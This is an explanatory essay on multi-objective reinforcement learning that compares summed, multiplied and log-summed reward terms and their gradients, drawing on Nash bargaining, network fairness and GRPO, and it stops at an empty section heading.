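# Training on products of rewards: how the gradient of a sum of logarithms behaves

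## Reward terms, products and sums of logarithms

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number (the *reward*), and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The system's *policy* is the rule by which it turns a situation into an output. One number often can't capture everything a designer wants. For example, a delivery service should reach every district, and a car should be quick without making its passengers ill. The designer then has several *reward terms* and must combine them, because an optimiser needs a single quantity to maximise. Designers usually add the terms. The alternative is to multiply them, which amounts to adding their logarithms. Multiplying can change which policy is best, and the logarithm also changes how training moves towards that policy.

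The running example is a chat assistant. A grader gives each of its responses a mark for helpfulness, $f_1$, and a mark for harmlessness, $f_2$, both between 0 and 1. We first assume that each candidate policy has one fixed pair of marks, with no randomness.

### Three ways of combining the terms

With $n$ reward terms $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and optional fixed weights $w_i$, the three objectives are:

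- the sum objective, $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$;
- the product objective, $f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n$;
- the log-sum objective, $w_1 \log f_1 + w_2 \log f_2 + \dots + w_n \log f_n$.

Here are three invented policies for the assistant, with all weights equal to 1 and natural logarithms.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Product | Log-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
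| Refuses nearly everything | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Complies with nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.14 | −1.95 |
| Middling on both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The middling policy comes last under the sum and first under the other two. No choice of weights in the sum puts it first. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, the compliant policy beats it whenever $w$ exceeds about 0.44, and the refusing policy beats it whenever $w$ is below about 0.53, so at least one of them beats it for every $w$. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of sums in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, using a smaller example in which equal weights rank a policy worth 10 to one user and 0 to another above a policy worth 4 to each. They also describe a practical version of the problem, in which a delivery company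 raises the reward for its neglected districts and then neglects different ones.

The product may still be the wrong objective. A designer who cares far more about harm than about help might find a harmlessness of 0.5 unacceptable, however high the product is.

The product and the log-sum rank the policies in the table the same way, and they always will under the assumptions made so far. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so with equal weights the log-sum objective is the logarithm of the product objective. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, a policy with a larger product also has a larger log-sum, and the same policy maximises both. With unequal weights, the same argument applies if each weight becomes an exponent in the product, since $w_i \log f_i = \log f_i^{w_i}$.

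The argument requires every term to be positive, because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. It also requires each term to have a single value for each policy. If scores vary randomly from response to response, the designer has to average them either before or after taking the logarithm, and the two generally give different results.

The $n$-th root is also an increasing function, so the geometric mean $(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n)^{1/n}$ gives the same ranking. When the terms are the utilities of different people, economists call this quantity Nash social welfare. Fan and colleagues use the name for the geometric mean. In *FairDICE*, a method for learning fair policies from a fixed dataset, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) use it for the sum of logarithms, which ranks policies the same way.

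If the grader starts marking helpfulness out of 10 instead of out of 1, the helpfulness term in the sum grows tenfold and the ranking of policies may change. The product grows tenfold for every policy, and the log-sum gains the constant $\log 10$, so their rankings stay the same. Fan and colleagues count this as a reason to use the product, since nobody then has to tune the relative scales of the terms. Adding a constant to a term can still change the product's ranking, because it shifts that term's zero point.

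### Where the product comes from

Maximising a product of utilities is an older idea than reinforcement learning. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect from a deal when each can refuse it. He set both utilities to zero if they did not cooperate and showed, from a few general conditions, that the solution is the available deal that maximises the product $u_1 u_2$ of their gains.

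In Nash's worked example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash lists, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60 and the sum is 17. Maximising the sum would instead leave the ball with Bill, because it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which raises the sum to 18 but lowers the product to 56 and makes the deal less even.

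The logarithmic form became familiar through computer networks, where many users share links of limited capacity. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed two classes of algorithm for regulating sending rates and proved them stable around an optimum that satisfies a criterion of *proportional fairness*. An allocation is proportionally fair if no feasible change makes the users' percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. Suppose two users have rates of 2 and 8, which could change to 3 and 6. The first user would gain 50 per cent and the second would lose 25 per cent, so the original allocation is not proportionally fair, even though the change would lower total traffic from 10 to 9. A small proportional change in a rate is approximately equal to the change in its logarithm, so when the feasible rates form a convex set, the proportionally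 fair allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates.

### From an objective to a training step

A real policy is a neural network with a vector of adjustable parameters, $\theta$, and nobody can list all the policies in a table and pick the best. Training climbs instead. The gradient $\nabla_\theta F$ is the vector of slopes of an objective $F$ with respect to each parameter, and *gradient ascent* repeatedly takes a small step in that direction:

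$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta F(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. At this point the equivalence of product and log-sum stops being the whole story. Two objectives can share a summit and still have different slopes on the way up, and the log-sum multiplies the gradient of each term by $1/f_i$, its inverse-value weight.

For a language model the objective usually depends on outputs that the model samples at random. One sampled output, or in a game or a robotics task one whole sequence of states and actions, is a *rollout*. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(y)$ for the reward. The average reward is $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$, a sum over far too many responses to compute. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up course, derives the standard way round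 this. Since the derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ by $\pi \nabla \log \pi$, and the gradient becomes an average over the policy's own outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

A *policy gradient* is an estimate of this quantity from a batch of rollouts. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* gives the version for trajectories, usually called REINFORCE. The method samples responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Training uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates the grader, so the grader can be a person or a unit test.

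The logarithm of the *policy's probability* appears in every policy gradient formula, whatever the objective. Newcomers can easily confuse it with the logarithms of *reward terms* in the log-sum objective, which appear only if the designer puts them there.

Policy gradients are noisy, and much of the craft lies in reducing the noise. Subtracting a *baseline*, a number that does not depend on the sampled response, leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own outputs is zero. OpenAI recommend as baseline the average return that the policy expects from its current position, which a second network usually has to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dispensed with that second network, which is typically about as large as the policy itself. Its algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of $G$ responses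 to the same question, 64 in the paper's own training run, and converts their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ into

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

This is *group normalisation*, and $A_k$, the *advantage*, replaces the raw reward in the policy gradient. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. *RePO* (2025) traces this weakness to questions that are much too easy or much too hard and to policies whose outputs have lost their variety. The formula as written also divides zero by zero in this case. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to follow instructions with several constraints at once, adds a small constant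 to the standard deviation.

Group normalisation matters for products of rewards because it removes the effect of scale. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Taking the logarithm changes the relative spacing of the rewards, and normalisation generally does not undo that change.

Many tasks have a reward of only 0 or 1: the answer to a sum is right or wrong, and a harm classifier lets a response through or blocks it. The *pass rate* of a prompt is then the probability that the checker accepts a rollout,

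$$p_\theta(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r(y) = 1\big),$$

which one estimates by the fraction of sampled rollouts that pass. It is also the average reward for that prompt, since averaging zeros and ones gives the share of ones.

### What a term can be

So far, $f_i$ has been a fixed number. In training, it can be a score on one sample, an average, or a probability, and the gradient of its logarithm behaves differently in each case.

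**A score on one sample.** The grader marks a single response, giving $r_1$ for helpfulness and $r_2$ for harmlessness, and the designer uses $\log r_1 + \log r_2$ as the reward for that response. The policy gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,(\log r_1(y) + \log r_2(y))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The gradient has no factor $1/r_i$, because training does not differentiate the grader. The logarithm only changes the scores. A response marked 0.2 instead of 0.1 earns the same extra reward as one marked 0.8 instead of 0.4. The gradient is therefore not literally "divided by the current value" here, though the logarithm does enlarge differences among low marks.

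**An average return.** A *return* is the total reward of a rollout, often with later rewards discounted, and $J_i$ is the average return for term $i$ under the policy. Kim and colleagues work with the objective $\sum_i \log J_i$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_i \log J_i = \sum_i \frac{1}{J_i}\, \nabla_\theta J_i.$$

The factor $1/J_i$ now appears, and it multiplies the contribution of term $i$ in every rollout, good or bad. The algorithm needs $J_i$ to apply this factor, but in practice has only an estimate. Differentiating the product itself gives the same factors. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works with how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, and finds that the derivative of the product of average returns is the product times the sum of each term's reward divided by its average return. Unlike both works, Fan and colleagues compute the geometric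 mean within each trajectory before averaging, so two methods described as maximising Nash social welfare can train towards different policies.

**The probability of an event.** When the term is a pass rate, *RL2ML* (2026) sets the two gradients for a single prompt side by side: ordinary reinforcement learning follows $\nabla_\theta p$, and maximising the logarithm follows

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla_\theta p.$$

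A pass rate is an average return, so the same algebra applies. But the logarithm of a single sample's reward is 0 for a success and undefined for a failure, so the designer can only use the logarithm of the probability of success. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the full gradient. Dividing by the probability of success turns an average over all rollouts into an average over the successful ones, so the update raises the log-probability of the outputs that passed, as if they were examples to imitate.

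In this last case, the terms are often prompts rather than qualities. The objective is then the sum of $\log p$ over the training set, where $p$ is the policy's pass rate on a prompt, and the factor $1/p$ in the gradient gives more weight to prompts that the policy rarely gets right. The group normalisation used in GRPO has a similar effect by accident. A 0/1 reward has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it gives a hard prompt a weight of roughly $1/\sqrt{p}$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this between the constant weight of ordinary reinforcement learning and the logarithm's $1/p$. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, the weights are 1 for the plain average, about 10 for group normalisation and 100 for the logarithm. At 99 per cent, the logarithm's weight is almost 1 but group normalisation's is again about 10, so GRPO also gives a large weight to prompts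 that the policy has nearly mastered.

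## The inverse-value weight and why it favours balance

The derivative of $\log f$ is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$. Applying this rule to each term of the log-sum objective gives

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_i w_i \log f_i(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{f_i(\theta)}\, \nabla_\theta f_i(\theta).$$

The gradient of $\sum_i \log f_i$ is $\sum_i \nabla f_i / f_i$, while the gradient of the plain sum $\sum_i f_i$ is $\sum_i \nabla f_i$. Dividing by $f_i$ gives a term's gradient more weight when its value is low. The derivation requires $f_i$ to depend smoothly on the parameters, as an average return or a pass rate does. It also assumes that the goal is to increase each $f_i$, because for losses the same weight works against balance.

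### Relative gains

If a small training step changes term $i$ by $\Delta f_i$, the log-sum changes by approximately $\sum_i w_i\, \Delta f_i / f_i$. The ratio $\Delta f_i / f_i$ is a relative gain, so an increase of 0.02 on a value of 0.2 is a gain of 10 per cent. Gradient ascent on the sum follows the direction in which absolute gains add up fastest, and gradient ascent on the log-sum does the same for percentage gains.

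Suppose the chat assistant averages 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and the fixed weights $w_i$ are both 1. The inverse-value weights are then 10 and 1.11, and the product is 0.09. Adding 0.1 to helpfulness doubles the product to 0.18, while adding 0.1 to harmlessness raises it by one ninth, to 0.10. The sum of the two averages rises by 0.1 in either case. The gradient is accurate only for small steps, and 0.1 is a large step for a term whose value is 0.1. Multiplying the weight of 10 by this step gives a predicted gain of 1 in the log-sum, but the actual gain is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the weight falls from 10 to 5 as helpfulness rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

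Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write out the policy gradient for any smooth function of several average returns. Each term has its own advantage $A_i$, which here means the amount by which an action's expected return for that term exceeds the policy's average. The algorithm adds these advantages together, using the current slopes of the objective as weights. For the log-sum with equal fixed weights, the combined advantage is

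$$A = \sum_i \frac{A_i}{J_i}.$$

When average helpfulness is 0.1 and average harmlessness is 0.9, a response that scores 0.15 and 0.7 has advantages of +0.05 and −0.2. These add up to −0.15, so training on the plain sum makes the response rarer. The log-sum divides each advantage by the corresponding average, which gives $0.5 - 0.22 = +0.28$, so it makes the same response more common. Once average helpfulness has risen to 0.5, a response with the same advantages would get $0.1 - 0.22 = -0.12$ under the log-sum, and training on either the sum or the log-sum would make it rarer.

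Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, use the term pseudoreward for the quantity that replaces the reward in such calculations. For the log-sum, it is $\sum_i w_i r_i / J_i$. An ordinary policy gradient method can use this pseudoreward if it recomputes the weights $w_i / J_i$ as the policy changes.

A large weight does not guarantee that the weaker term gets most of the update, because the weight multiplies that term's gradient, which may be small. Suppose helpfulness is the weaker term and is hard to move, with a gradient of length 0.01 against 1 for harmlessness. With weights of 10 and 1.11, the two contributions have lengths 0.1 and 1.11, so harmlessness still contributes most of the update. The inverse-value weight shifts the update towards the weaker term only relative to the update from the plain sum.

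Where the gradient is zero, training has no direction in which to improve:

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{f_i}\, \nabla_\theta f_i = 0.$$

At such a point, the weighted relative gains and losses from any small change in the parameters cancel. With two terms and equal fixed weights, a change that raises one by 1 per cent lowers the other by 1 per cent. Kelly's criterion for proportional fairness is the corresponding condition on outcomes instead of parameters. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, write it as

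$$\sum_i \frac{x_i - x_i^*}{x_i^*} \le 0$$

for every feasible allocation $x$, where $x^*$ is the fair one. The inequality is there because the optimum may lie on the edge of the feasible set, where a change can be possible in one direction and impossible in the reverse.

### Rescaling a term

Multiplying the first term by a positive constant $c$ changes its gradient to $c\,\nabla f_1$ and its inverse-value weight to $1/(c f_1)$, so the constant cancels and the gradient of the log-sum is unchanged at every point. The rescaling therefore preserves the ranking of policies and, with exact gradients and the same step size, the path that training takes.

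With the log-sum, a robot designer who rewards speed and battery life can switch from metres per second to kilometres per hour without changing the gradient. In a plain sum, the switch would multiply the pull of the speed term by 3.6. A fixed weight in a plain sum both converts units and expresses importance, and a change of unit upsets both. In the log-sum, $w_i$ only expresses importance. For small changes, a 1 per cent gain in term 1 is worth as much as a gain of $w_1/w_2$ per cent in term 2. This is convenient when the terms have no natural common unit, for example when one is a time and another is the output of a learned grader with an arbitrary scale.

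### What the log-sum balances

"Balance" could mean equal levels, and the log-sum does not in general produce those. Suppose two terms compete for one resource, and the second gets ten times as much out of it. If a share $x$ goes to the first term, then

$$f_1 = x, \qquad f_2 = 10(1 - x).$$

Take two terms, $x$ and $10(1-x)$, with $0 \le x \le 1$. Their sum is $10 - 9x$, which is largest at $x = 0$, where the terms are 0 and 10. The sum of their logarithms is $\log x + \log(1-x) + \log 10$. Its derivative, $1/x - 1/(1-x)$, is zero at $x = 1/2$, where the terms are 0.5 and 5. Adding a floor inside both logarithms would lower this $x$ slightly, which favours the second term. A third objective, *max-min*, maximises the smallest term and gives $x = 10/11$, where both terms are about 0.91.

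At the log-sum's optimum, the second term is still ten times the first, but each is half of its own maximum. With the whole resource, the first term could reach 1 and the second 10.

The inverse-value weights at that point are 2 and 0.2. Their ratio of ten equals the rate of exchange between the terms, since raising the first by one unit lowers the second by ten. If the exchange were one for one, the log-sum would favour the smaller term until the two were equal. The log-sum therefore satisfies the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, which Fan and colleagues list among the desirable properties of a welfare function. Under this principle, a one-for-one transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one should raise total welfare if it is too small to reverse their order. The tenfold gap remains here because one-for-one transfers are not possible.

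Both terms fall below their maximums by the same percentage in this example because the trade-off is a straight line running from zero to each term's maximum. On a curved trade-off, such as $f_2 = 1 - f_1^2$, the log-sum's optimum is at about $f_1 = 0.58$ and $f_2 = 0.67$, which are 42 and 33 per cent below their maximums. But at any smooth interior optimum with equal weights, a small percentage increase in one term lowers the other by about the same percentage.

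Training on an ordinary weighted sum may not produce balance, even with the weights frozen at their optimal values. In the example, those values are 2 and 0.2, and the objective becomes $2x + 0.2 \times 10(1-x)$, which equals 2 for every $x$, including the two extremes. More generally, Kim and colleagues point out that a sum with these weights may have several optimal policies with different welfare. The balance comes from the weights changing as the terms change, which frozen weights cannot do. However, Kim and colleagues also prove that with a suitable penalty for straying from the dataset on which the policy trains, the weighted sum and the welfare objective have the same unique optimal policy, provided that the weights are the ones that solve the penalised problem. A designer would still have to find those weights, which their method learns during training.

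### The α-fair family

The logarithm belongs to a family of functions with one adjustable parameter, α, which Mo and Walrand used to describe the sharing of network capacity:

$$U_\alpha(f) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \neq 1, \\[2mm] \log f & \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

The derivative is $f^{-\alpha}$ in both cases, so maximising $\sum_i U_\alpha(f_i)$ multiplies the gradient of each term by $f_i^{-\alpha}$. At α = 0 every weight is 1 and the objective is the plain sum. At α = 1 each term gets the inverse-value weight, $1/f_i$. For the assistant with helpfulness 0.1 and harmlessness 0.9, the weight on helpfulness is 9 times the weight on harmlessness at α = 1, 81 times at α = 2 and about 59,000 times at α = 5. When α is large enough, hardly any gain in the higher term can make up for a loss in the lower one. Mo and Walrand prove that the optimal allocation approaches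 the max-min allocation as α grows.

In the example with $x$ and $10(1-x)$, setting the derivative to zero gives $f_2/f_1 = 10^{1/\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ controls how much of the tenfold difference in productivity remains as a difference between the levels of $f_1$ and $f_2$.

| α | Share $x$ | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9.09 | 9.18 |
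| 1 (log-sum) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 2.40 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 2.23 |
| Limit (max-min) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

If both terms were equally productive, every α above zero would give an even split. Mo and Walrand similarly note that when users share a single link, any increasing, strictly concave function, not just the logarithm, gives them equal shares. The choice of α matters only when a gain in one term requires a larger or smaller loss in the other.

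Mo and Walrand illustrate such a difference with a network of two links in series. One long connection uses both links, and two short connections use one each. If both links have capacity 1, maximising the sum gives the long connection nothing, maximising the log-sum gives it one third, and max-min gives it one half. Max-min gives all three connections the same rate, but the long one then uses twice as much of the network's capacity as either short one. Mo and Walrand say it is controversial which allocation is fair.

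Several fields use the family. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) matches α = 2 to how TCP, the internet's standard transmission protocol, allocates bandwidth. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) applies the family to training one model on several tasks, where the case α → 1 corresponds to the existing method Nash-MTL. Fan and colleagues describe the same rankings using generalised means with exponent $p = 1 - \alpha$, so their Pigou–Dalton condition, $p < 1$, holds for every α above zero.

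The gradient is invariant to the scale of each term only when α = 1, because multiplying a term by $c$ multiplies its contribution to the gradient by $c^{1-\alpha}$. Marking helpfulness out of 10 instead of out of 1 would multiply its contribution by ten under the plain sum and divide it by ten at α = 2. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) mentions two further possible justifications, Nash's axioms and later models of rational bargaining, but doubts that the bargaining argument establishes in general that the result is fair. According to *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024), the usual criticism of the whole family is that one often cannot tell in advance which α suits an application.

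The amount of total reward lost for balance depends on the task. In the table, moving from the sum to the log-sum reduces the total by 45 per cent. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller reduction in a simulated grid of four rooms, where an agent can walk to any of three goals and each goal adds to a different reward term. They trained on 300 trajectories from a random policy. The policy for the sum went mostly to the nearest goal and earned a total of 0.086, while the policy for the log-sum spread its visits and earned 0.082, about 5 per cent less. Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all terms are equal and 1/3 when only one of three terms is above zero, rose from 0.500 to 0.996. This is a toy environment, and the loss would have been larger if one goal had been much further away.

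### Local optima and unequal weights

The argument for balance has so far assumed that training finds the optimum. Because the logarithm is concave, the log-sum is a concave function of the *terms*, so over a convex set of possible values every local maximum is also a global one. But training changes the terms only through the parameters $\theta$. As Ganesh and Aggarwal point out, each average return is generally non-concave in $\theta$, and so is the combined objective.

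Training can therefore stop at an unbalanced policy. Suppose the assistant refuses nearly everything, again scoring 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and small changes to its parameters alter only the wording of the refusals. The gradient of helpfulness is then zero, and the inverse-value weight of 10 leaves it at zero. If harmlessness is also at a local peak, training stops there with a product of 0.09, even if very different parameters would score 0.7 and 0.8, with a product of 0.56. Training on the plain sum can get stuck at the same point.

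Theory gives some assurance that gradient ascent can maximise the log-sum, under certain conditions. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, usually with a discount on later steps. An average return is a linear function of this measure, so the log-sum is a concave function of it. *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (2021) explains that when the parameters can represent any policy, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, and the training problem becomes convex when written in terms of them. The paper calls this property hidden convexity. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, used it to prove that a form of gradient ascent reaches the global optimum for concave objectives, with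 an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Their proof covers policies whose action probabilities can be adjusted separately in every state. A neural network shares its parameters across states and may be unable to represent the best policy. Barakat and colleagues extend guarantees of this kind to larger problems, also under assumptions, but for objectives that are not concave in the occupancy measure they guarantee only a point where the gradient is close to zero. The logarithm adds another condition because its slope has no upper limit near zero. Ganesh and Aggarwal note that α-fair objectives are smooth enough for their analysis only if every average return stays above some positive level.

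With several learners, even an idealised algorithm may not reach the best outcome. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a group of agents on the α-fair sum of their returns, updating one agent at a time. They prove that the objective never falls and that every policy the procedure can settle on is a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can improve the shared objective by changing its behaviour alone. A better and more even outcome may still exist if two agents would have to change together to reach it.

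Their experiments used two simulated dilemmas. In Common Harvest, apples regrow only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked, and in CleanUp, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. The researchers tried α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone receives the same amount. Higher values of α mostly gave more equal outcomes, and in Common Harvest the fair algorithms also seemed to collect slightly more apples than versions trained on the plain sum. The shaded bands in their plots show the range within a moving window of one training curve, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

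Performance often deteriorated above α = 1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which make the update depend almost entirely on the worst-performing agent. If that agent fails to explore or gets stuck in a local optimum, the gradients become volatile and the whole group trains badly. Limiting the size of each policy update only partly helped. The same effect occurs at α = 1, but more weakly.

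The fixed weights $w_i$ can also move the optimum away from an even split. In the example with $x$ and $10(1-x)$, the weighted log-sum is largest at $x = w_1/(w_1 + w_2)$. Weights of 3 and 1 give the first term three quarters of the resource, and weights of 1 and 99 give it one hundredth. Mo and Walrand tested the same rule in a simulated network where five connections shared a bottleneck. They set the weights to 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, a ratio of 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 : 9. The measured throughputs were in the ratio 1 : 2.66 : 4.43 : 6.26 : 7.98, which is close to the weights, with a modest shortfall at the upper end.

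*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group as the study of apple-gathering agents, uses unequal weights to represent partial selfishness. Each agent maximises a sum of logarithms with weight 1 on its own return and an altruism weight on everyone else's. With an altruism weight of 0.25, the first of the two agents in the example keeps 80 per cent of the resource if it controls the split and gets 20 per cent if the second agent does. Neither split is balanced, although each maximises the controlling agent's sum of logarithms.

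### When a plain sum is the better choice

Percentage gains are a sensible measure only if the designer cares about percentages. Suppose $f_1 = x$ and $f_2 = 10(1-x)$ are the profits, in millions, that one company earns from two products. A million from either product is worth the same to the company, so it should put everything into the second and earn 10 million. Maximising the log-sum gives $x = 1/2$ and a total of only 5.5 million, because it protects the first product's profit, which the company has no reason to do. The plain sum suits terms like these, which share a unit and add up to something that one party wants. It can also suit terms that belong to different people, if the aim is to do the most good in total and the size of a benefit matters more than who receives it.

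A plain sum is also easier to control when one term matters more than another by a known amount. If the assistant's designer judges one point of harmlessness to be worth five points of helpfulness, a sum with weights of 5 and 1 applies that rate everywhere. With the same fixed weights in a log-sum, the rate depends on the marks. At 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, the effective weights are $1/0.1 = 10$ and $5/0.9 \approx 5.6$, so a point of helpfulness counts for almost twice as much as a point of harmlessness. The designer could restore the intended rate at those marks by raising the fixed weight on harmlessness to 45, but if helpfulness then improved to 0.5, the rate would become 25 to 1. No pair of fixed weights keeps the rate constant, because a term's effective weight in a log-sum falls as the term improves.

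Because its rate is constant, the sum may settle on an extreme policy, as it did among the three policies in the first table. If the designer wants a minimum standard of harmlessness, a constraint expresses this more directly than either objective. Zhang and colleagues include problems of this kind, in which one average return is maximised while an average cost is kept below a limit $C$. They suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty such as the logarithmic barrier, which adds a small multiple of $\log(C - \text{cost})$ to the objective. The barrier's gradient also contains an inverse-value weight, but the value is the remaining margin, $C - \text{cost}$. The weight is small while the cost is well below $C$ and grows without bound as the cost approaches $C$.

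## Taking the logarithm of each sample or of the average

A policy's rewards usually vary from one rollout to the next, and "maximise the log-sum" then has two meanings. The designer can take the logarithms of each rollout's scores and average the results, which gives the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log r_i\Big],$$

or average each reward term first and take the logarithms afterwards, which gives

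$$\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}[r_i] = \sum_i \log J_i.$$

### The Jensen gap

*Jensen's inequality* states that $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)] \le \varphi(\mathbb{E}[X])$ for any concave function $\varphi$ and random quantity $X$. The logarithm is concave, so a straight line between two points on its graph runs below the curve. If a mark is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the average of the two logarithms is −0.714, while the logarithm of the average mark, 0.5, is −0.693. Applying the inequality to each term and adding up gives

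$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log r_i\Big] \le \sum_i \log J_i,$$

with equality only if none of the terms varies. The difference between the two sides is the *Jensen gap*. When the scores stay close to their averages, a Taylor expansion puts the gap at about $\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(r_i) / (2J_i^2)$. The same variance therefore opens a wider gap in a term with a low average.

The gap can reverse the ranking of two policies. Policy A for the chat assistant always earns 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. Policy B earns either (1, 0.01) or (0.01, 1) with equal chance, so half of its responses are helpful but harmful and half are harmless but useless. It averages 0.505 on both terms. The table also includes a policy C, which earns either (1, 1) or (0.01, 0.01) with equal chance.

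| Policy | Average of the log-sums | Log-sum of the averages | Average product | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| B | −4.605 | −1.366 | 0.010 | 0.255 |
| C | −4.605 | −1.366 | 0.500 | 0.255 |

A scores much higher than B if we take the logarithm first, but slightly lower if we average first. The products show the same reversal. Fan and colleagues use almost the same pair of policies. One gives a reward of 1 to one of two users, chosen at random, and nothing to the other. The second gives both users slightly less than 0.5.

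The reversal occurs whenever B's low mark $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 0.25. B's averages are $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, which is more than 0.5 for any positive $\varepsilon$, so B scores higher on the log-sum of the averages. Its average log-sum is $\log \varepsilon$, which is below A's when $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.25 and falls without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

Policy C shows that the average log-sum does not measure balance within a response. B and C score the same on it, although every response from C has equal marks and every response from B has very unequal ones. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i \log r_i]$ depends only on how often each term takes each value, not on which values occur together. It penalises low marks equally whichever responses they occur in. The average product does depend on which values occur together, because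 it equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two terms, which is −0.245 for B and +0.245 for C.

When rewards are random, the product and the log-sum no longer rank policies the same way if we average after computing them. C has a higher average product than A but a lower average log-sum. Its average geometric mean is also higher, at 0.505 versus 0.5. If we average each reward first, each policy again has a single value for each term, and all three measures rank the policies the same way.

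### The two policy gradients

The policy gradients of the two objectives have the same form and differ only in the reward assigned to each rollout. When the logarithm comes first, that reward is $\sum_i \log r_i(y)$, with no inverse-value weight. When the averaging comes first, it is the pseudoreward $\sum_i r_i(y)/J_i$, where the current weights $1/J_i$ are the same for all rollouts.

Suppose policy B occasionally produces a response with marks of 0.5 and 0.5. Taking the logarithm first gives this response a reward of −1.39, compared with an average of −4.61, so its advantage is +3.22 and training makes it much more common. Averaging first gives it a reward of $1/0.505 = 1.98$. The average reward under these weights always equals the number of terms, here 2, so the response has an advantage of −0.02 and training makes it slightly rarer.

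The shared weights instead correct a policy that favours one kind of response. If B shifts to producing (1, 0.01) in 90 per cent of cases, the averages become 0.901 and 0.109. A response with marks (1, 0.01) then scores 1.20, and one with marks (0.01, 1) scores 9.19. Training pushes the policy back towards an even mixture, although both kinds of response are bad in one respect. Taking the logarithm of each sample gives both kinds a score of −4.61, regardless of the policy's other responses.

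In an example from Kim and colleagues, an agent makes one choice between two actions, which give rewards of (1, 4) and (3, 1) on two reward terms. The log-sum of the averages is largest when the agent takes the first action with probability 0.583, which gives average returns of 1.83 and 2.75. The weights are then 0.545 and 0.364, and the weighted rewards sum to exactly 2 for both actions, so the gradient favours neither. The average log-sum is largest when the agent always takes the first action, because $\log 4$ is greater than $\log 3$. More generally, a mixture of actions can be better than any single action when the weights depend on the averages, but not when the reward of each action is a fixed number.

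### Balance in each output or across outputs

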